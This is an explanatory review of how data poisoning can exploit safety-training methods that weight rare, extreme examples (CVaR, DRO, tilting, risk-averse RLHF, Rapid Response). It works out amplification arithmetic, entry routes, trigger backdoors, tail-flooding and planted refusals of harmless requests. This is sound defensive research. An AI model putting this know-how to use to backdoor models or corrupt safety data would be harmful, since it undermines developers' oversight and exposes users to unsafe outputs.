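# Data poisoning of safety training that gives extra weight to rare, extreme examples

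## What tail-emphasising training and data poisoning are

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone plants or alters training examples to change what a model learns. Tail-emphasising training methods give extra weight to the rarest examples or to those on which a model does worst. Developers have a reason to use these methods in safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers, because a few severe failures can do more damage than many small ones. But the extra weight may also give an attacker who adds a few examples that look like severe failures far more influence over the model than the number of examples would suggest.

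### Why an average can hide severe failures

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output on one example is from what the trainer wanted. In a safety example, the trainer might want the model to refuse a request for help with a fraud, and the loss is high if the model gives that refusal a low probability. No setting of the model's parameters suits every example equally well, so the trainer has to choose how to combine the losses into one number to minimise. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss, so each of N examples has a weight of 1/N.

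That choice allows occasional large losses on difficult examples for the sake of a good average, as Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*. Speech recognition systems, for example, can do well overall and still be inaccurate for people with minority accents, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) note in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

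How much an average conceals depends on how the losses are distributed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the losses of 10,000 safety examples follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the share of examples with a loss above x is e^(−x). About 3,700 of the losses exceed 1, about 500 exceed 3, and only about 67 exceed 5. The worst 100 examples account for less than 6% of the total loss. Halving the loss on all 100 would lower the average by 2.8%, and ordinary training would value this no more than cutting the losses of the other 9,900 by 3%, which lowers the average by the same amount.

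Rare failures also survive in language models that have gone through safety training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, choosing the most probable next word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The second measure is demanding, since one harmful answer in 10,000 counts against the model, but such rare failures matter at the scale on which companies deploy these systems. A model that receives a million queries a day, and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully, produces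 one harmful answer a day on average.

Limiting average harm can leave the severe tail unchanged. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Their tail is among the possible responses to one prompt, whereas the tail in the set of 10,000 is among examples, but the same mathematics applies to both.

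### Measuring the tail

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a distribution. Write L for the loss and α for the tail fraction, the share of examples, counted from the highest loss down, on which a method concentrates. The value at risk (VaR) is the loss that exactly a fraction α of examples exceed:

P(L > VaR) = α

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over that worst fraction:

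CVaR = E[L | L ≥ VaR]

With α = 1%, the tail of the 10,000-example set holds 100 examples. The VaR solves e^(−x) = 0.01, which gives ln 100, or about 4.61. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the losses above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, so the CVaR is about 5.61. At α = 100% the CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the single largest loss. (Conventions vary. Finance papers often label the measure by 1 − α, so that "99% CVaR" means a tail fraction of 1%, and work on language models often uses rewards in place of losses, which puts the tail at the low end.)

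As a training objective this definition is awkward, because the threshold moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, were concerned with investment portfolios, and they found a formula that does not need the VaR in advance:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Raising t by a small step increases the first term by that step and reduces the second by the step times the share of losses above t, divided by α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of losses lie above t, and rises once fewer do. It is lowest when exactly a fraction α of losses lie above t, and this value of t is the VaR. The total there is the VaR plus the average amount by which those losses exceed it, which is the CVaR. In the example, the expression is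 t + 100e^(−t), which equals 7.98 at t = 3, reaches its minimum of 5.61 at t = 4.61, and rises to 6.25 at t = 6.

A trainer can thus adjust the model and t together in a single minimisation. For neural networks, the procedure is rougher in practice than in theory. Curi and colleagues note that only about a fraction α of the examples in a random batch affect the update, and that the formula multiplies their effect by 1/α.

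### The worst reweighting

The CVaR has a second reading, and it is the more useful one for thinking about attacks. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it for N examples as

CVaR = max over q of Σ qᵢLᵢ, with every qᵢ between 0 and 1/(αN) and all the qᵢ adding up to 1

The qᵢ are weights on the examples. An example's normal share is 1/N, and the constraint caps its weight at 1/α times that. In the set of 10,000 with a 1% tail fraction, the cap is 1/100, a hundred times the usual 1/10,000. The maximum comes from giving the example with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the weight runs out. Here that happens after 100 examples, and the other 9,900 get no weight. If αN is not a whole number, the last example to receive weight gets whatever is left.

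Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a stated set. It is appealing because its guarantee does not require anyone to identify the vulnerable cases beforehand. If the CVaR at 1% is low, the average loss is at least as low on every group that makes up 1% or more of the data. Other versions of DRO limit how far the weights as a whole may depart from equality, and so spread the extra weight less abruptly. Duchi and Namkoong show that a broad family of these versions is equivalent to controlling tail losses, with the CVaR as a limiting case. In several of their experiments, performance improved in the tail but fell moderately on average.

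Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for a future in which the mix of cases is different. It does this with a mathematical opponent that shifts weight among examples the trainer already has. It offers no protection against a real opponent who tampers with the examples themselves, so the word "robust" can mislead.

### Poisoned data and the contamination model

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker may want to degrade the model generally, change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs, or install a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Some attackers also control the labels of the examples they plant, and their knowledge of the system ranges from almost nothing to everything.

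Statisticians have a compact way to describe such data, which goes back to Peter Huber's work in 1964 and which *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) sets out:

observed data = (1 − ε) × clean data + ε × arbitrary data

The contamination share ε is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, and "arbitrary" means that the analysis assumes nothing about the poisoned data's content. In Huber's model the attacker can only add points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts this with a stronger adversary, who sees the sample first and can then add, modify or remove points. Someone who uploads material to a public collection is closer to Huber's attacker, while someone with write access to a developer's own files is closer to the stronger adversary.

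Contamination by an attacker is a different problem from accidental error, even at the same rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the established theory on learning yes-or-no classifications. If chance flips each label independently with some fixed probability below one half, many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy given enough data, because the correct label for each input remains the more likely one. Against an adversary, more data cannot reduce the error below a minimum that depends on ε, the share of examples contaminated. For algorithms that give a fixed answer to each input, this minimum is ε/(1 − ε) if the adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples, and 2ε if the adversary also picks the subset.

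With ε at 0.2%, those floors are about 0.2% and 0.4%. They apply to the error rate over all cases for the best possible algorithm, so their small size doesn't mean that the error will be small on the worst 1% of cases, or for a method designed to give those cases extra weight.

### Twenty planted examples

If 20 of the 10,000 safety examples are planted, they make up 0.2% of the data and get 0.2% of the weight under ordinary training. When the trainer instead minimises the CVaR with a tail fraction of 1%, all the weight goes to the 100 examples with the highest losses, at 1/100 each. The attacker's share of the weight then rises to 20% if all 20 planted examples are among those 100.

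The planted examples do not have to look extraordinary for this to happen. When they take 20 places in the tail, the cut-off rises only from about 4.61 to about 4.83, so a loss of 5 is enough, and some 67 genuine examples have losses of 5 or more. As a side effect, the 20 genuine failures with losses just above the old cut-off drop out of the tail and lose all their weight.

Careless errors would rarely have as much effect as deliberate poisoning. If 20 examples were picked at random from the clean set, an average of 0.2 would fall in the tail. Mislabelled examples tend to have higher losses than randomly picked clean ones, so some do reach the tail in practice. But they push the model in scattered directions, whereas an attacker can make all 20 poisoned examples push it in the same direction.

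The 20% figure describes one moment in training. When the model begins to fit a planted example, its loss on that example falls, and the example may leave the tail. A fifth of the weight may be more than enough to install a backdoor or too little to change anything, depending on what the model learns from the genuine examples. The arithmetic shows only that an opportunity for attack exists and that it grows as the tail fraction shrinks.

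The VaR is harder to manipulate than the CVaR. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that an arbitrarily small contamination share ε, placed far enough out, can move both the ordinary average and the CVaR by any amount, while the VaR hardly changes as long as ε is smaller than α. The VaR is stable because it ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. A model whose worst failures have a loss of 6 can therefore have the same VaR as one whose worst failures have a loss of 600, and that difference is what matters for safety. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider the CVaR's sensitivity to large losses an advantage.

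Any method that responds to extreme losses will also respond to planted ones, unless something other than the size of the loss separates the planted examples from the real ones.

Robust statistics, which studies data that depart from their assumed model, has two measures of how vulnerable a method is to such data. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to one chosen point. The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

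## How safety methods give rare bad cases extra weight

How much a planted example can change a model depends on the weight the training method gives it. Some tail-emphasising methods cap the weight of a single example no matter how high its loss is, while others let one example determine the entire objective.

We can compare the methods on one scale by expressing the weight of example i, wᵢ, as a multiple of its normal share, 1/N. Ordinary training gives every example wᵢ = 1, and under any other method the weights still average 1. The calculations again use the set of 10,000 safety examples, with exponentially distributed losses that average 1.

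### Weights that follow the loss

CVaR has the simplest rule, setting wᵢ to 1/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere. If α is 1%, a loss of 5 and a loss of 500 both get a weight of 100, as long as both are in the tail.

Levy and colleagues also analyse versions of DRO that use the chi-square divergence, which measures how unequal the weights are by averaging (wᵢ − 1)²/2 over the examples. One version allows any weights but charges a price λ for inequality, so the mathematical opponent maximises

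average of wᵢLᵢ − λ × average of (wᵢ − 1)²/2

Raising wᵢ slightly gains Lᵢ and costs λ(wᵢ − 1). Since the weights have to average 1, the opponent shifts weight between examples until the net gain, Lᵢ − λ(wᵢ − 1), is equal for every example that has any weight left. Rearranging gives

wᵢ = (Lᵢ − η)₊ / λ

where η is the threshold that makes the weights average 1. Examples below η get nothing, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.

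With λ = 0.01, the threshold in the 10,000-example set is 4.61, the same as the CVaR threshold for a 1% tail, but the weights above it are quite different. An example with a loss of 5 gets about 40 times the normal share, and one with a loss of 5.61 gets 100 times. If an attacker plants one example with a loss of 10, about as high as the worst genuine example, it gets about 530 times the normal share, or 5.3% of all the weight. A planted example with a loss above about 110 would get all the weight.

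The other chi-square version limits the divergence to a fixed maximum ρ, which caps any single weight at 1 + √(2ρ(N − 1)). At ρ = 49.5, the smallest limit that allows the CVaR weights for a 1% tail, one example can still reach 996 times its normal share, about ten times the CVaR cap.

Exponential tilting makes the weight rise faster still. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with

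(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tLᵢ))

and the resulting weight is

wᵢ = e^(tLᵢ) / average of e^(tLⱼ)

The number t is the tilt. At t = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training, and as t grows it approaches training on the single highest loss. A negative tilt gives high losses less weight, which can make training more robust, and it can be combined with a positive tilt. Li and colleagues prove that, for generalised linear models, raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's largest loss or reduces its average loss.

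At t = 0.5, e^(tL) averages 2 over the 10,000 examples. An example with a loss of 5 gets about 6 times the normal weight, and one with a loss of 10 gets about 74 times, which is gentler than CVaR with a 1% tail. But a single example with a loss of 20 would get more than half of the total weight. Li and colleagues tried positive tilts from 0.1 to 200, and at t = 5 each additional unit of loss multiplies the weight by 148. When examples arrive one at a time, the trainer has no batch to average over for the denominator. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) warns that the factor e^(tL) can then explode, and that the trainer has to choose the learning rate carefully.

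Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, instead reduces the weight of easy examples. It multiplies the usual loss, −ln p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and γ is often 2. The factor is at most 1, which it reaches when the model gets an example completely wrong. It averages one third in the 10,000-example set, so a completely wrong example counts for three times its normal share.

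That figure stays modest only while many other examples are still hard. Suppose that, late in training, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 9,980 genuine examples and still fails completely on 20 planted ones. Each genuine example then has a factor of 0.0001, and these factors add up to about 1. The factors for the planted examples add up to about 20, which is 95% of the total.

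Of these methods, only CVaR caps the extra weight an example can get at a level that doesn't depend on the losses or the size of the dataset. It weights examples by how their losses rank, regardless of the gaps between those losses. Under chi-square DRO and tilting, an attacker who can raise a planted example's loss can increase its weight without planting another.

### Weights that follow groups or earlier mistakes

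Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, as Nguyen notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022). In a safety dataset, the groups could be languages or categories of harm. The trainer minimises the average loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst. In its pure form, the method puts all the weight on that group, so each of its n examples gets wᵢ = N/n. In practice, trainers usually shift the weight gradually, multiplying each group's weight at every step by an exponential of its loss.

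An attacker's gain depends on the group labels. If the worst group has 100 examples and the attacker planted 20 of them, the planted examples get 20% of the weight, the same as under CVaR with a 1% tail. If the 20 planted examples form their own group with the highest average loss, they get all the weight, and each gets 500 times its normal share. A planted example in a group that the model handles well gets almost no weight, however high its own loss. Even without an attacker, Nguyen observes, group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation, meaning constraints that stop a model from memorising its training data.

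A cruder approach weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared it with other schemes on a set of images deliberately divided unevenly among 100 classes. When the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest, inverse-frequency weights raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7%. At a ratio of 200, these weights lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 25.3%, while focal loss raised it slightly, to 38.2%.

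Wang and colleagues' scheme reached 43.1% at the same ratio. It gives extra weight to classes that appear in few training batches but reduces the weight of classes with a high average loss. A trainer can therefore give extra weight for rarity or for high loss without doing both.

Group labels are expensive, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method that does without them on the training data, though it may use some on a much smaller validation set. The trainer first fits an ordinary model, with regularisation, and notes which examples it gets wrong. A second model then trains on the same data, with extra weight on the examples from that list. If the list holds m examples and each counts k times as much as an unlisted one, the weight of a listed example is

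wᵢ = kN / (N + (k − 1)m)

which is always below k. Suppose the first model fails on 300 genuine safety examples and all 20 planted ones, and the trainer sets k at 50. Each listed example then gets about 19 times its normal share, and the attacker's part of the weight rises from 0.2% to 3.9%. The long list of genuine mistakes dilutes the gain.

These weights stay fixed throughout the second training run, so, unlike under CVaR, a planted example keeps its weight even after the model has learned it. Researchers have since tested Just Train Twice with poisoned data. The list can also be wrong without any poisoning. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the first stage may fail if the first model overfits the training data, since a model that has memorised its hard examples no longer gets them wrong.

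### When the model writes its own tail

All these methods use a fixed set of examples, and an attacker who plants an example chooses both the request and the answer the model should learn. Many language models learn from their own responses instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model responds to a set of prompts, and a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of responses, scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some systems add a cost model, which scores only harmfulness.

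Tail-emphasising RLHF concentrates on the responses with the worst scores. An attacker can't plant these responses directly, because the model writes them during training, but can plant prompts or plant comparisons in the reward model's training data.

Planting prompts alone is a weak attack if the reward model scores responses accurately. The attacker can pick prompts that reliably lead to bad responses, and these will take up part of the tail, but training then teaches the model to respond better to those prompts. The harm is mostly that other failures get less weight.

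An unreliable reward model is more dangerous, because the tail consists of whatever it scores lowest. Suppose it wrongly gives its lowest scores to 1% of responses, all of them safe. With a tail fraction of 10%, those responses make up a tenth of the tail, and training pushes the model being trained away from them with ten times the usual force. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons would try to cause such errors, for instance on refusals that follow a trigger phrase.

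Such errors also occur without an attacker. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined the cost model of Safe RLHF, a widely used method that limits the average harmfulness of a model's responses. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the response said it could not be done without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this response 0.80, which is unsafe. It also gave an unsafe score, 0.70, to a reply that refused to help obtain sensitive government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

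Pandit and colleagues blame both sensitivity to keywords and the use of comparisons. When a comparison pairs two harmless responses, the model has to give the slightly less safe one a higher cost. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of responses. For example, five responses have five safety labels but form ten pairs. Their own cost model learns from absolute labels of safe or unsafe, and it scored the same two responses 0.05 and 0.35. Their training method applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds a limit, so it does not emphasise the tail. They argue that constraining every response would make training brittle, because the largest violation would drive it.

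Three methods nevertheless bring the tail into RLHF, and they define it in different ways.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to whole batches of responses. Training begins with a model that has already learned from positive or non-toxic text. In each round:

1. The model receives B prompts and writes a continuation for each.
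2. A fixed reward model scores the continuations. The score that counts for training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
3. The trainer ranks the continuations and keeps the B₀ with the lowest scores.
4. Only these B₀ continuations affect the update.

At first B₀ equals B, so nothing is left out. After a set number of rounds, B₀ falls linearly to αB and stays there. The delay matters because a model trained only on its failures from the start would have few successes to learn from. Once B₀ reaches αB, each continuation the trainer keeps has 1/α times its normal weight. Chaudhary and colleagues compare settings with α between 0.2 and 0.4, which make the weight 2.5 to 5 times normal, far below the hundredfold weight of a 1% tail.

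They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, whatever the tone of the opening. The other two were to continue Wikipedia comments and passages from RealToxicityPrompts without producing toxic text. The baselines included ordinary RLHF, supervised training alone, a prompt asking for positive or non-toxic text, and two specialised methods, DExperts and Quark.

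On the worst film-review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −2.01 for Quark, −1.16 for ordinary RLHF and −0.44 for Risk-Averse RLHF. On the worst toxicity prompts, where a higher score means less toxic text, Risk-Averse RLHF scored 2.06 to ordinary RLHF's 1.69 on Wikipedia, and 2.83 to 2.56 on RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity gains are more certain than the film-review gain of 0.72. Across three training runs, the standard deviations were below 0.08 for toxicity, but for film reviews they were 0.37 with ordinary RLHF and 0.51 with Risk-Averse RLHF.

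The gains came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to good text, went from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 with the other settings fixed raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The same pattern appeared in a single run on film reviews with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, where the tail score improved from −1.51 to −1.11 and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. These models are small and old, and steering the tone of a film review is very different from refusing a dangerous request.

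Because the ranking spans different prompts, a difficult prompt gets extra weight as a whole. If planted prompts make up 2% of a batch and always fall in the tail, they account for 10% of the update at α = 0.2.

### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the whole distribution of harm costs for the model in training with that of a reference model, the same model before RLHF. For each model, Q(q) is the cost at position q when its responses are ranked from least harmful (q = 0) to most harmful (q = 1). The model in training is safer in the strongest sense if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at every q. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

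Since strict dominance is hard to enforce, RAD requires a total improvement of at least κ:

average over q of w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ ≥ κ

In each step, the trainer samples responses, scores them with the cost model and estimates the two cost curves. It rewards responses whose costs fall below the important points on the curve, and it computes the gradient from a smoothed version of the formula. A multiplier adjusts how much the whole constraint counts relative to helpfulness, depending on whether the model meets the target.

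The function w(q) sets how much weight each position on the curve gets. A constant w(q) = 1 weights all positions equally. The CVaR choice sets w(q) to 1/α in the worst fraction α and to 0 elsewhere. The linear choice, w(q) = 2q, reaches only 2 at the most harmful end, and a power function, w(q) = (1 + λ)q^λ, reaches 1 + λ. These weights depend only on rank, so a more extreme cost at the same rank gets no extra weight, although it still enlarges the gap that the weight multiplies.

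The requirement also has a gap, because the subscript plus counts positions where the new model is worse as zero instead of deducting them. A large improvement among mild harms could therefore satisfy a constraint with equal weights even if the worst harms became worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost falls by at least κ when no position becomes worse, and they report that such reversals typically approach zero near the end of training.

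The RAD experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using BeaverTails, a public collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmfulness. The cost model rated 55% of responses as safe after supervised training alone and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights and 96% with exponential weights, but only 92% with equal weights and 88% with nearly all the weight at a single point on the curve. Its advantage over Safe RLHF is therefore small and depends on the choice of weights. The same cost model also supplied the training signal, so its ratings are not an independent measure of safety.

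GPT-4o-mini compared answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. It rated RAD with exponential weights above Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons, rated Safe RLHF higher in 20%, and rated the rest as ties. With CVaR weights, RAD won 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF won 25%, but results varied between training runs by more than that gap. With equal weights, Safe RLHF did slightly better than RAD.

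Focusing on the tail also has drawbacks. The CVaR version reduced the weighted cost of the tail compared with Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its answers won less often on helpfulness.

### Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning

A developer who uses Risk-Averse RLHF has to fix α before training. Liu and colleagues train one model that accepts α as an input, so an operator can choose how cautious the model is after training. During training, they pick α at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A small network turns the chosen α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% more parameters to the smallest model they tested.

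The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a second small network to predict the threshold for each prompt and each α. The model writes 32 responses to a prompt. All responses above the threshold receive the same credit, however good they are. A response below it loses credit in proportion to its shortfall, multiplied by 1/α. The smallest α in training is 0.1, so the largest multiplier is 10.

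This method defines the tail among the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so every prompt has equal weight however badly the model does on it. A planted prompt is therefore less useful to an attacker than under Risk-Averse RLHF, where the worst prompts can displace the others. The method also gives no extra weight to a rare kind of request on which all responses are bad.

Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the Llama results on a harmlessness task with 19 categories of harm. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the scores of the worst 20% or the worst 80%. Higher scores mean safer responses.

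| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Prompt that describes the desired caution | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained for the α of the test | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning | 8.68 | 9.44 |

Comparing the two fixed values of α gives the clearest evidence in this literature of what tail weight can achieve. The worst fifth of responses scored almost three points lower after training at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary RLHF, than after training at α = 0.1. The more cautious α = 0.1 model also did better on the broad measure. On film reviews with the smallest Pythia model, training at α = 0.1 did worse on the broad measure (0.79 against 0.89), but the variation between runs was larger than that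 difference.

The single adjustable model matched the separately trained ones, with differences well within the variation between runs. Most of these scores come from reward or cost models, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. They also used another language model to compare answers from the Pythia-70M versions, and on the harmlessness task it rated the separately trained models' answers as better in 52% to 56% of cases. They found no accepted procedure for choosing α, and they warn that an operator could misuse the control by setting a large value to weaken the model's caution.

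### Amplification by copying

A developer can also give a rare case extra weight by adding more training examples like it, while keeping an ordinary average as the training objective. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) do this in *Rapid Response* for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help despite its safety training. They argue that because no defence has stopped every jailbreak, developers should watch for new ones and react quickly.

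When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, a language model (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes new prompts in the same style for other harmful purposes. The developer generates 1,000 such variants for each jailbreak strategy, even if only one real case is available. The most successful of five defences uses the variants and a set of harmless queries to retrain a guard model, which screens prompts before they reach the main model.

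Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind the same guard model. After one observed example of each strategy, the retrained guard reduced the success rate of new attempts with the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate of modified versions, such as requests in Morse code after the guard had seen other ciphers, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, partly because the researchers set the guard's threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

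A further experiment separates the effect of variety from the effect of weight. In the condition without variants, the researchers repeated the one observed jailbreak until the dataset was as large as the full set of variants. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the guard trained on 1,000 different variants. Each strategy had the same weight in both conditions, so the improvement came from the variety. Other defences gained less. Filters based on text patterns roughly halved their failure rate, and a method that adds protective text to the user's prompt barely improved.

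This approach brings large benefits from very little data, but it works only if monitoring detects the jailbreak, and it comes too late where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Peng and colleagues also expect that attackers who know about the system may design attacks to exploit it. The detected jailbreaks come from users, any of whom could be an attacker, and one submitted prompt can become 1,000 differently worded training examples.

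### Triggers and maximum weights

In the table, N is the number of training examples.

| Method | What triggers extra weight | Largest weight, as a multiple of the normal share |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | A loss among the worst fraction α | 1/α |
| Chi-square DRO with a penalty | A loss above the threshold, in proportion to the excess | N |
| Chi-square DRO with a limit ρ | A loss above the threshold, in proportion to the excess | 1 + √(2ρ(N − 1)), but never more than N |
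| Exponential tilting | A high loss, with weight rising exponentially | N |
| Focal loss | A low probability for the correct answer | About 3 in the 10,000-example set; no fixed cap once most examples are easy |
| Group DRO | Membership of the worst group, which has n examples | N/n |
| Just Train Twice | A mistake by the first model | Below the factor k that the trainer chooses |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | A low score among responses to different prompts | 1/α (2.5 to 5 in the settings compared) |
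| Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance | A high rank in the distribution of harm costs | The peak of w(q): 1/α for CVaR weights, 2 for linear weights |
| Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning | A low score among responses to the same prompt | 1/α (up to 10 in training) |
| Rapid Response | An observed jailbreak | 1,000 variants from a single observed case |

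## How planted examples reach safety data, and how few are needed

A high maximum weight helps an attacker only if planted examples get into the data. Many people contribute to a language model's training data, and developers can vet only some of them.

### Ways in, and what an attacker might want

Attackers have the most opportunity to plant examples in text on the public web. Developers collect this text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which models learn most of what they know. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and through it about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining collection.

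Later training stages use smaller datasets from fewer people. Developers often buy fine-tuning sets, which pair requests with model answers, from outside contractors. An attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although researchers have studied how practical this would be much less than they have studied poisoning web text. A dishonest annotator can corrupt human preference labels just by choosing the worse of two answers. If a developer also trains on users' feedback, anyone with an account can contribute. Collections of reported jailbreaks are even more exposed, because they come from people who are already attacking the system. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can poison the Rapid Response pipeline through the jailbreaks it learns from.

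The methods designed for language models that give extra weight to rare, extreme examples all work after pretraining. Poisoned web text therefore reaches them indirectly, through a model that has already learned the planted behaviour. The other routes put planted examples directly into the data that such a method would weight.

Most researchers assume that the attacker wants to make the model unsafe, usually through a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. A model with some safety training gives harmful answers a low probability, so a planted example that contains one starts with a high loss and tends to fall in the tail. An attacker might instead want the model to refuse harmless requests, perhaps only on one subject. Examples of such refusals can also start with a high loss, because the model gives them a low probability too.

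Tail emphasis also lets an attacker fill the tail with planted examples so that real dangers lose weight. Pushing genuine failures out of the tail was only a side effect when 20 planted examples entered it, but it is the purpose of this attack. The planted examples don't have to teach anything harmful, as long as they stay difficult for the model. This attack would also be hard to notice afterwards, since the only symptom is that some old failures remain.

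### A near-constant number

Earlier studies of pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, and the task would get harder as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models. The planted behaviour was to produce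 gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset and 0.00016% for the largest model, where they had a similar effect at less than a twentieth of the share. Both percentages are far below the 0.27% of Dolma that an attacker might reach through Wikipedia.

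Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to safety training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions mixed with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests were paired with refusals, and the other half contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

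In a simpler test, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results. These imply that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three for Llama and five for the German task, although the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

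*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for backdoors that make a model secretly call a software tool. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Close to the threshold, whether a run acquired the backdoor depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate whether it had.

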